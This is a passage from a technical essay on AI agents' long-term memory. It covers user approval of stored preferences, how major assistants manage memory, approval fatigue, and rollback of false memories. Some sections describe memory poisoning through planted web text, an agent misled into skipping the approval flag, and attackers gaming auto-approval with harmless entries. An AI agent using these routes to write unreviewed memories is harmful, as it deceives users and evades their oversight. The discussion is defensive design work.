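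Qi and colleagues have prepared a test of whether false memories change an agent's later decisions, but they have not run it. Their results therefore show how much work a review takes, but not how much difference it makes to prevent those errors.

### How steady users are about themselves

A user's confirmation carries more authority than an expert's, but users are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on their memories. Ten of the participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time. Strong preferences stayed the same in 74% of cases and slight ones in 59%.

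These people were choosing between texts, and "I'm vegetarian" is surely more stable than a preference between two texts. But a candidate such as "prefers concise answers" is close to what they were judging. A gate might therefore store a candidate that gets a clear "yes" and keep one that gets a hesitant "yes" as provisional.

The same participants didn't consistently want their memories used. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the model was told to use personal context wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the result doesn't describe the average answer. Still, it lowers the estimated harm of a false rejection, because users sometimes prefer the answer without the memory. It also means that a user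 who confirms a preference as true hasn't necessarily agreed to every use of it.

A language model can't simply answer for the user. A model acting as judge saw the memories and both answers, and it predicted 59.6% of the participants' clear preferences, close to what it would have scored by always guessing the more common choice.

People also differ in how they want to be consulted. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted to be able to edit the stored memories and mark them as outdated or wrong, and didn't mention being asked each time. A few interviews can't show how common either preference is, but they are a reason to let users choose the form of review.

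### Five points at which to ask

The user can review a candidate at several moments, and each has a different weakness.

| Form of review | When the user sees the entry | Effort for the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question before storage | Before the entry can affect anything | One decision per candidate | Many questions about entries that may never matter |
| Notice afterwards, with undo | Just after storage | A glance, unless something is wrong | Silence leaves the entry active |
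| Periodic digest | Days or weeks later | Several decisions at once | The user may have forgotten the evidence |
| Editable list | Whenever the user looks | None until then | The user may never look |
| Question at first consequential use | When the entry would change an outcome | One decision per entry that comes into play | The agent has to recognise what is consequential |

Odin AI's *Memory Settings* describes a product that combines the first and third forms. Proposed memories stay under a "Pending" tab, each with the message that prompted it and a confidence score, until somebody approves or rejects them. The reviewer can go through several in one sitting. This protects the user only if pending memories don't influence the agent before they are reviewed.

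A notice with an undo button interrupts users less than a request for approval, but silence then counts as agreement. Agents already store proposals that users ignored as facts, and an unread notice would make it look as if the user had agreed to them. The notice works better for explicit requests, because a user who has just asked the agent to remember something can check the wording at a glance.

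An editable list leaves the user to find the errors. *What should AI forget?* (2026) draws on earlier user studies in which people were often surprised by what a system had kept, and uncomfortable when an inference seemed wrong. Showing people the memory improved their opinion of the chatbot, but the paper argues that such controls leave users to repair the memory "one memory at a time". A list is still needed for entries that become outdated, because no question asked when they were stored could have caught them.

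An agent can ask fewer questions if it waits to confirm each memory until the first time that memory would affect something consequential. If it proposes 30 memories in a month and only six would ever change a booking, a message or a purchase, the user answers six questions instead of 30 and can see what depends on each answer. Each memory has to stay provisional until then, or it could influence the agent's behaviour without the user knowing. The agent also has to count filtering a flight search as consequential. If it asks only before payment, the user approves a dawn flight without learning that the agent left out all the afternoon ones.

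### What ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Muse do

The makers of these four assistants mostly rely on storing first and letting users correct the result.

ChatGPT shows some users a summary of what it remembers and others a list of individual saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct the summary, and "Sources" under a reply may identify the past chat, file or email that contributed to it. OpenAI also says the summary can omit details and the sources may not show every factor behind a response. So a user may read the whole summary and find nothing wrong, but ChatGPT may still hold a wrong preference about them.

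Claude saves entries during a chat without asking and sorts them into topics. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that everything Claude remembers appears in a list of these topics, where the user can read, change or delete each one. A user who makes the effort can therefore check the entries thoroughly.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), eligible users can view, add to, correct or delete the contents of Gemini's memory summary, or ask Gemini what information it has about them.

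Muse, Meta's personal agent, infers more actively. Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that Muse can act on details a person "only mentioned once", without waiting for repetition. Users can see and edit what it remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or reset it completely (Meta, *Muse Now Available in the UK*, 2026).

Booth (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, reports that Muse's internal instructions have the agent map users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* adds that Muse updates the user's profile every hour and can infer goals the user never stated. Meta didn't dispute the findings. Users can open Muse's files in a file browser, but hourly updates produce far more material than most people would ever review.

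Under one rule in its instructions, Muse should work from the available evidence and treat an invented detail as worse than a gap, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*. This rule works only if the model follows it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a system should write a memory only when it reflects legitimate user intent and carries a record of its origin. Microsoft also wants deterministic software to enforce access to memory, because prompting alone isn't a reliable security boundary.

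### Consent for sensitive inferences

The four assistants differ most in how they treat sensitive subjects. By default, Claude doesn't store information about topics such as health, ethnicity, religious beliefs or politics. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user allow such memories. After that, a notice appears each time it saves something sensitive. Older versions of the mobile app can't display this notice, so Claude doesn't save the entry there. This is sensible, because otherwise it would store sensitive information without notifying the user.

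Claude's memory excludes some categories of information even if the user asks to store them, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users have a choice about the rest because some people find useful what others consider sensitive. It gives the example of a gluten allergy, which is useful for Claude to know when planning a week of meals.

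OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if the user shares it, and advises reviewing the settings and sources or using a temporary chat. Google says that Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalise its answers. Under EU and UK data protection law, Google relies on the user's consent for the Memory feature. But a user who consents to the feature once doesn't know which conclusions Gemini will later draw from their chats.

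A separate opt-in for sensitive topics, as in Claude, comes closer to informed consent, but the system first has to recognise that a candidate is sensitive. "Has coeliac disease" is easy to classify, but "always buys gluten-free bread" may pass as a shopping preference while revealing much the same thing. In the ChatGPT audit by Dash, Wu and colleagues, the model's labels of this kind often differed from those of human annotators. Permission to store health information also doesn't make a guess about someone's health correct, so the support check still has to run.

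Asking users before storing an inference can also do harm. If an agent asks whether to remember that the user is depressed, it has already made the inference and displayed it where someone else might see it. For sensitive subjects, it seems better to drop inferences silently and store only what the user stated after opting in. None of this helps the friends and relatives in Muse's notes, because they are never asked.

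### Approving without reading

Every form of review that uses questions depends on people reading them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from permission prompts for agents' actions, which resemble memory prompts but usually concern a more immediate risk.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval prompts, cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. One participant clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes switched them off. The 93% rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. Using a model, Dash, Wu and colleagues found weak or no support for about 9% of ChatGPT's memories. A careful reviewer of those memories would approve about 91%, which is close to the approval rate of someone who accepts everything without reading it.

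A better test shows people requests they ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants to approve actions, some of which overreached. Participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions in the human-in-the-loop condition and 46.1% in an automatic condition. Those who had written permission rules in advance approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions their rules referred back to them. Because the rules had already decided the other cases, the comparison doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. But in an initial sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop condition.

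These rates affect how to read GovMem's figure of 0.032, which counts only automatic decisions. GovMem leaves another 83 candidates to a reviewer, 46 of them not labelled safe. If the reviewer approved all 37 safe candidates and 40.3% of the others, about 19 doubtful memories would enter the store, and roughly 23% of everything stored would be doubtful. This estimate uses a rate from a different task, and some of the 46 might be acceptable after narrowing. But it shows how much a gate's apparent accuracy can depend on an attentive reviewer.

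Attention also seems to fade with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the same reviewers' early and later decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the effort reviewers put into comments fell. The size of the submissions stayed flat, and approval of human-written code declined over the same period. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code had improved. But Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits better, because the reviewers also left the code waiting longer, which they wouldn't be expected to do if they simply trusted it more.

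*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, users had allowed actions without a prompt, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for users to decide properly. Because the paper covers only reports of trouble, it doesn't show how often approval goes wrong overall.

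Meta's executives gave a similar reason for limiting how often Muse asks for approval, telling Axios that frequent requests can lead people to approve reflexively (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse therefore asks before more sensitive actions and every purchase, but lets lower-risk actions proceed if the user has already authorised them. A memory gate could follow the same principle, but it would have to rank candidate memories by what they could change later.

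### When approval becomes automatic

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations across different agent systems, with an optional approval step. A proposed memory that needs approval can't be retrieved while it awaits review. The reviewer sees how it would change the current memory and can approve it, reject it or merge it with an existing entry. Writes don't need approval by default. The program requesting a write can flag it for approval, but an agent misled by hostile text could leave the flag off, and the write would then skip review unless a separate policy rule caught it.

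To reduce the number of prompts, the accompanying interface offers an opt-in feature that tracks patterns the reviewer always approves or rejects, and begins to "auto-allow after N consistent decisions". A log records each automatic decision. The feature's safety depends on how large *N* is and what counts as the same pattern, but the description doesn't specify either.

A short run of approvals is weak evidence that a pattern is reliable. If 9% of a pattern's candidates are wrong, the chance that five in a row are right is 0.91⁵, or about 62%. Even a reviewer who reads everything would therefore often unlock automatic approval for a pattern with a substantial error rate. By the 3/*n* rule mentioned earlier, supporting an error rate below 1% would take about 300 decisions without an error, and few people will review that many memories of one kind.

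A reviewer who clicks "approve" out of habit makes the problem worse, because five approvals would be enough for the feature to create a standing rule, even if the reviewer gave them little thought.

The approval pattern may also be too broad. A user might approve "prefers aisle seats", "prefers vegetarian meals" and "prefers trains for short trips", all of which the user had stated. If these all count as travel preferences, the agent could store "prefers early flights" without asking, even though it inferred that from a single trip to a wedding. An attacker could exploit this by supplying a few harmless entries first and a harmful one once the prompts stop.

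Several limits would make automatic approval safer. The gate could restrict each learned rule to one source, one kind of field and one scope, let the rule expire, and still show the user a random sample of the entries it covers. It could also exclude inferred and sensitive preferences from automatic approval. Automatic rejection is less dangerous, because the user can repeat a preference that the gate wrongly rejected.

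Munirathinam has planned but not yet run a study with 10 to 20 operators. It would mainly measure whether the approval step makes the median review faster than approving everything blindly. Speed matters for the review burden, but the study would also need to count the planted errors operators catch.

### What the prompt should show

When a file prompt shows a request without its consequences, the user may not know what they are approving. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The prompt "Remember that you prefer early flights?" also leaves out where the idea came from, which trips it covers, and what the agent would do with it.

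A fuller prompt for the wedding flight could contain four pieces of information:

| Part | What the user would read |
|---|---|
| Claim | You prefer early flights. You didn't say this; it is a guess. |
| Evidence | You booked one dawn flight, to reach a noon wedding. |
| Scope | All future trips |
| Effect | Flight searches would leave out departures after 8:00. |

This layout makes the gap between one wedding and all future trips easy to see. The label on the claim follows *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which recommends memory views that separate what users stated from what the system interpreted, and temporary states from recurring preferences. The paper also suggests letting users review details before storage, choose how long to keep them, or limit them to one session.

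A confidence score, like the one Odin displays, is less useful than the evidence for an entry. In the health-record test, planted entries received perfect trust scores, and a user who saw those scores would have good reason to approve the entries.

When the agent first proposes a memory, the effect is the hardest part to fill in because the later tasks aren't known yet. When the agent first uses the memory, it can state the effect exactly, for instance that it is about to leave out 14 afternoon flights. It can then offer answers that set the scope, such as "this trip only", "work trips" or "always". If it asks an open question instead, the user may just reply "fine", which could mean any of the three.

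Ordinary code should assemble the approval prompt from the exact memory entry and the original passage. If the model writes the prompt itself, text planted in a web page could influence both the memory and its description, and the user might approve a harmless sentence while the agent stores a different one.

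## Recovery tests: undoing a bad write

If a user deletes "prefers early flights" from the agent's list of memories, the agent may still choose early flights. It may already have copied the idea into a profile summary, linked other notes to it, or made it a step in a travel procedure. The search index may also keep the entry's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning that the agent uses to find related text. Deleting the entry also doesn't cancel any flights the agent has already booked because of it.

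### What survives a deletion

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai et al., 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti, by deleting, correcting or otherwise invalidating records and counting the affected items that the agents could still use. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of these items remained usable, and more than 92% of the agents' later actions relied on invalidated information. None of the six systems can withdraw everything that depends on a record.

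Much of what remains after a deletion is text the model wrote itself. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations. The language model that wrote the memory copied 60 of them exactly into summaries or extracted facts. After an ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with access to all the files could recover 70 of the 71. Mem0 also saves the text of a deleted memory in a history table, which helps a user who wants to reverse the deletion but means the text isn't fully erased.

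An agent can also draw a deleted conclusion again from the evidence that remains. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) placed 456 private facts in long conversations, each with indirect evidence elsewhere in the history, then deleted the message that disclosed each fact and everything derived from it. Models given the remaining evidence could still work out 85–99% of the facts. The researchers designed that evidence to be sufficient, so real histories may reveal less. Still, if the wedding booking stays in memory, the agent may again infer from it that the user likes early flights.

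Asking the agent whether it has forgotten is a poor test. In the simplest of Zhang and colleagues' memory designs, the agents answered only 57–60% of the questions through their own search, even though the remaining records supported 96–99% of the answers. The agents might have found the missing evidence if asked a different question.

### Four records that rollback needs

To undo a bad write without losing everything that came after it, an agent has to keep four kinds of record:

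- **Append-only versions.** Each change adds a new version and leaves the old one in place.
- **A pointer to the active version.** The agent uses only the version that the pointer selects, so moving the pointer back restores the earlier value.
- **Links to derived memories.** Each summary, note or procedure lists the memories it came from.
- **A log of actions.** Each booking, message or purchase lists the memories that influenced it.

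In an invented example, an agent stores a user's early flight to a wedding as an event in March, then infers that the user prefers early flights. Over the next three months, it builds on that preference and also learns unrelated things. In July, the user says, "I hate early flights. That one was for a wedding." The agent could follow the links from the preference and undo only what depends on it, or restore a full snapshot from just before the inference.

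| Item | Undoing only what depends on the preference | Restoring the March snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| March: "Took a dawn flight to reach a noon wedding" | Stays | Stays |
| March: "Prefers early flights" | Becomes inactive, with a note that it was wrong | Becomes inactive |
| April: profile summary with "likes early starts" | The agent withdraws it and rewrites it from the other sources | Returns to the older summary |
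| May: travel procedure that picks the earliest departure | The agent withdraws it and rebuilds it without that step | The whole procedure is gone |
| June: new home airport | Stays | Lost |
| June: "Vegetarian" | Stays | Lost |
| June: dawn flight booked for August | The agent asks the user whether to change it | Still booked, but the agent no longer knows about it |

Restoring the snapshot reliably removes the error, but it also removes the home airport, the diet and the agent's record of the August booking. With append-only versions, the lost entries are still in the store and the agent could reactivate them, but working out which ones are safe requires the same links that the selective method uses.

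The July correction should also be stored as a separate memory. Otherwise, the next consolidation could turn the wedding flight into a preference again.

Keeping old versions conflicts with erasure. As Ding and colleagues point out, a ledger that forbids changes to its history can't support deletion requests. Users who say "that's wrong" and users who say "forget I told you that" therefore need different operations. A correction should leave a trace that the agent can learn from, but a deletion should leave none.

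### MemTxn: restoring the complete active state

Cui and colleagues tested recovery in MemTxn, whose word-order rule for admitting entries was described with the support checks. Before an update, MemTxn saves a snapshot that records which version of each memory is active. To recover, it points every memory back to its saved version, marks the displaced versions as rolled back, and logs the repair. Both the old and new texts stay in the store.

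The researchers built memory states from 68 conversation histories and injected four kinds of fault. In each run, they closed and reopened the database to confirm that the fault had persisted, restored the saved state, then reopened the database again to check the result. In the hardest setting, the fault affected 16 of 64 active memories.

MemTxn had no failures in 272 runs, matching a comparison method that knew exactly which records the fault had changed. A simpler method, which restored only the memory that the update was supposed to change, failed in all 136 runs where the update had only partly gone through or the event log no longer agreed with the store. A single update can change a version, a pointer, an index key and an event record, so undoing only one of them leaves a mixture of old and new state.

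These faults damage the database, which makes them easier to detect than a wrong belief about a user. MemTxn checks that every pointer leads to an existing version and that the event log reproduces the current state. A false belief such as "The user prefers early flights" would pass both checks, because the agent stored it correctly. Cui and colleagues start their recovery tests after an outside detector has reported a problem, so that detector has to catch the wrong preference.

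They also exclude simultaneous updates, repeated faults, damage to the saved snapshot and physical loss of the storage. Each test restored the state soon after a single update, when the agent had learned little since the snapshot that restoring it could erase. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how well a snapshot would work after four months.

### Bringing back the displaced value

A bad write may replace a good memory. Suppose the user had said they prefer afternoon flights, and the agent replaced this with its inference from the wedding. Undoing the error should restore the afternoon preference without the user having to repeat it.

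Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built a system called Provenant Memory that can undo a bad write. When a new value replaces an old one, the system keeps both and adds a "supersedes" link between them. If the user later retracts the new value, the system follows the link back and reactivates the old one. If there was no earlier value, the slot becomes empty. Each further retraction moves back one more value in the chain.

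The test used 140 cases based on a text game about household objects. A message gives an object's location, and a false update then gives a different one. A retraction then says the update was wrong but doesn't repeat the original location, so the agent can answer correctly only if it still has the old value and can find it.

| Memory design | Correct when the retraction follows at once | Correct after 32 unrelated events |
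|---|---|---|
| Provenant Memory | 100% | 100% |
| The same design without keeping old values | 0% | 0% |
| Plain text, searched by similarity | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% |

The percentages cover only cases in which the system had accepted the false update. For Graphiti after 32 events, there were only 16 such cases.

Graphiti's result is the most informative, because the system had kept the old location every time. It marks replaced facts as invalid and has no operation that makes them valid again, so it stored the retraction as one more fact. A developer who sees old versions in a database can't assume the agent can return to them. The plain text store did surprisingly well without links, but its results worsened as more events came between the error and the retraction.

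The false update looked like a genuine one when it arrived. Before the retraction, the first three designs in the table gave the false location in at least 97.9% of cases. A support check would have passed the update, since the message did state that location. Rollback can therefore correct errors that no check of the source can catch.

Provenant Memory can also avoid some errors by delaying the choice between conflicting reports. When neither report was clearly newer or more reliable, it stored both and marked the conflict. After a later message settled the matter, it answered correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the plain text store. Storing both reports until then is a version of the gate's decision to hold a candidate.

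Ordinary conversation is harder than the game because the system first has to recognise that two statements concern the same thing. On chat histories, even with a larger model extracting the facts, Provenant Memory spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 slots, so most facts had no earlier value to return to. If "prefers early flights" and "likes morning departures" end up in separate slots, retracting one leaves the other active.

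### Passing the correction along

Correcting the preference doesn't correct the profile summary or the travel procedure that the agent derived from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system that passes the change along dependency links. It gives every memory one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Example after the July correction |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent can rely on it | "Vegetarian" |
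| Needs verification | Something that supported it has changed | "Likes early starts" |
| Historical only | It records a past decision based on the changed memory | "Recommended the 6:30 flight in June" |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | "Prefers early flights" |

When new evidence arrives, a language model identifies the memories it directly replaces, and the system marks them as superseded. Ordinary code then follows the links. A memory that the replaced one supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used that memory becomes "historical only". If two paths lead to the same memory, that memory takes the state further down the table. The system keeps all the text but favours active memories when answering questions about the present.

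Marking a wrongly inferred preference as "superseded" suggests that it was once true. If the user asks what they used to prefer, the agent might answer "early flights", even though the user never preferred them. Provenant Memory avoids this by distinguishing values that became outdated from values that were wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the current situation, one about the past, and one based on the false assumption that the old fact still held. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, while the best comparison system made 29. All of that difference came from the false-assumption questions. PACMI has a separate check for these, and removing it raised errors on those 100 questions from 3 to 50.

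The cascade contributed much less. Switching it off raised total errors from 3 to 11, which could be chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and up to five entries fitted into the model's input, so the model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. A cascade may matter more in a large store, but this test didn't include one. The researchers also supplied the dependency links, which a real agent would have to record itself.

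In the clearest result, a comparison system that let a language model rewrite old memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered 100% correctly. Overwriting an entry to correct it loses information that the agent may need later.

Zhao and colleagues also repair the affected memories. Their system first withdraws everything that depends on the bad record, so the agent can't use any of it during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and returns a rebuilt memory to service only if that memory and everything it depends on have passed a check. With complete links, the share of invalid memories still in use drops to zero by design.

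However, much of the withdrawn material isn't restored. In a test set whose histories include user preferences, the system restored 33.1% of the repairable memories after a correction but only 5.1% after a deletion. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 35.6% and 5.5%. Fewer memories are restored after a deletion because, unlike a correction, it provides no replacement to rebuild from. An agent could therefore ask "What should it say instead?" when a user deletes a preference, unless the user is trying to erase it.

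### Too few links or too many

Undoing a bad write depends on knowing which memories came from which. Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of recording this. The cautious rule links a new memory to everything in the model's input when the model wrote it. The narrower rule links it only to the three items closest to it in meaning.

The narrower rule misses connections. With summaries of whole sessions, it left the topic of 13 of the 71 deleted secrets readable in other memories. The cautious rule left none, but it removes far more. If a memory derives from *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, then:

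chance that the memory survives ≈ (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*

When the user deletes 1% of the messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one written from 100 has a 37% chance. In the experiment, the summariser was given whole sessions and earlier summaries, so a typical memory depended on well over 100 messages. Deleting 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories. When the model wrote its memories from four messages at a time, the same deletion removed 3.8%.

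The agent can recover much of the lost material by summarising the surviving messages again. With whole-session summaries, the deletion cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8, and new summaries brought it back to 27.9. This takes one model call per affected session.

To undo an inferred preference such as "prefers early flights", the agent can start from the preference itself and keep the original conversation. But under the cautious rule, every memory the model wrote with that preference in its input becomes suspect. An agent that loads its whole memory at the start of each session, as Hermes does, would soon have to link nearly every memory to every other. Later repairs take much less work if the agent loads fewer memories and writes new ones from short passages.

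A search by content can find copies that the links miss. *MemLeak* (2026) reports that, in its test with text and images, following the links reduced leaks from 48.7% to 12.0% of deleted facts. Having a model then inspect the remaining images reduced leaks to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21% of those images for removal. Such a search would suit sensitive information better than a flight preference.

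### When recovery causes new harm

Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any form of rollback. That count covers three kinds: restoring an agent's internal memory, compensating for a partly finished task, and reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Reversing outside effects is the rarest. None of the surveyed works reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The tests of MemTxn and Provenant Memory have begun to provide this data, but only for internal memory.

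Restoring the agent's memory can lead it to repeat actions it has already taken. If the agent has booked the August flight and is then restored to its March state, it no longer knows about the booking and may make another. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *ACRFence* with simulated payments. When the agent was restored to a point before a payment, it paid again in all ten trials. In ten trials without a restore, it never paid twice. Payment services often catch duplicates because the second request is identical to the first, but a language model may write the request slightly differently.

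Permissions can come back in the same way. A saved state may contain an approval that the user meant for one action and that the agent has since used. After the restore, the agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the receiving service rejected the reused approval only when it kept its own record of used approvals. A restore could also undo a restriction that the user has since placed on the use of a preference. The agent should therefore never restore permissions and limits together with ordinary memories, and should instead read the current ones from a separate record.

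Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible actions that survives every restore. Before the agent repeats an action, a model compares it with the log. If the two match, the agent receives the recorded result and doesn't act again. If they differ in substance, the system blocks the action until someone explicitly approves a new course. The researchers haven't built or tested this, and the model could make mistakes in the comparison.

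*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors enter and which controls catch them, describes another approach. A system called Planarian records a compensating action for each change it makes on a remote service and carries out these actions during a rollback. For the August flight, the compensating action would be a cancellation, which may cost money. No compensating action can undo a message that someone has already read.

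### Does easy undo justify a looser gate?

If users can undo a bad memory with one click, a developer might let the agent store more guesses and correct them later. This reduces false rejections and spares users many questions. Whether it's a good trade depends mainly on how soon someone notices an error and whether its effects are reversible. A rough formula for the cost of a false admission is:

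cost = *n* × *h* + *u* + *x*

Here *n* is the number of times the agent uses the memory before someone notices the error, *h* is the harm from each use, *u* is the effort of undoing the write, and *x* is any irreversible harm. Making undo easier lowers only *u*.

The Gemma gate from the support-check experiments is worth using if a false memory is at least 0.6 times as bad for the user as a missing one. Suppose a missing preference causes 1 unit of annoyance, each distorted flight search causes 0.2, and undoing the error causes 0.1. If the user notices after one search, the false memory causes 0.3 units, and the agent is better off without the gate. After three searches the total is 0.7, and the gate is worthwhile. If the first search leads the user to buy a non-refundable ticket, the gate is worthwhile even if the user notices right after that search.

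Indirect evidence suggests *n* can be large. ChatGPT saved most of its memories unprompted, so many users may not have known there was anything to check. In MemoryDojo, much of the harm from planted text came only in later sessions. In Qin and Lu's test, the false location stayed in use until a message retracted it. None of these results measures how many days a real user takes to notice a wrong preference.

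Ding and colleagues mention MTTR-A, a measure of how long a group of agents takes to detect and recover from drift in its reasoning. A developer could measure the same interval for stored preferences, from the write to the first correction. But measuring only corrected errors would make the delay look too short, because it leaves out errors nobody has found yet. Planting a few harmless false preferences, with the consent of test users, would give a better estimate.

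Delay also raises *u*. In an earlier run of Ameur and colleagues' experiment with a smaller model, deleting one message removed 58 derived memories on average, and as many as 234. Most of these memories accumulate in later sessions, so an error that takes one click to undo on the first day may require rewriting many summaries after a few months.

A looser gate is therefore easiest to justify for preferences whose effects the user can see. If the agent wrongly stores that someone likes informal greetings, the user will see the mistake in the next message, and correcting it takes almost no effort. But when a preference filters search results, its effects stay hidden. The agent could help the user notice a mistake sooner by including a few afternoon flights anyway and stating that it had sorted the list by a remembered preference.

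Rollback doesn't make up for a poor gate. When Cui and colleagues lowered the reliability of MemTxn's gate to 50% in a stress test, the system's recovery score fell from 100% to 65%, and its overall accuracy fell to 62%. These are controlled cases, but they suggest that a system that admits more errors will also leave more of them uncorrected.

A strict gate can also be reversible. If it holds doubtful candidates as provisional memories and keeps their sources, the agent can admit one later when the user confirms it or new evidence arrives. When the gate wrongly holds back a preference, the user has to repeat it, but the agent hasn't booked flights based on it or derived other memories from it.
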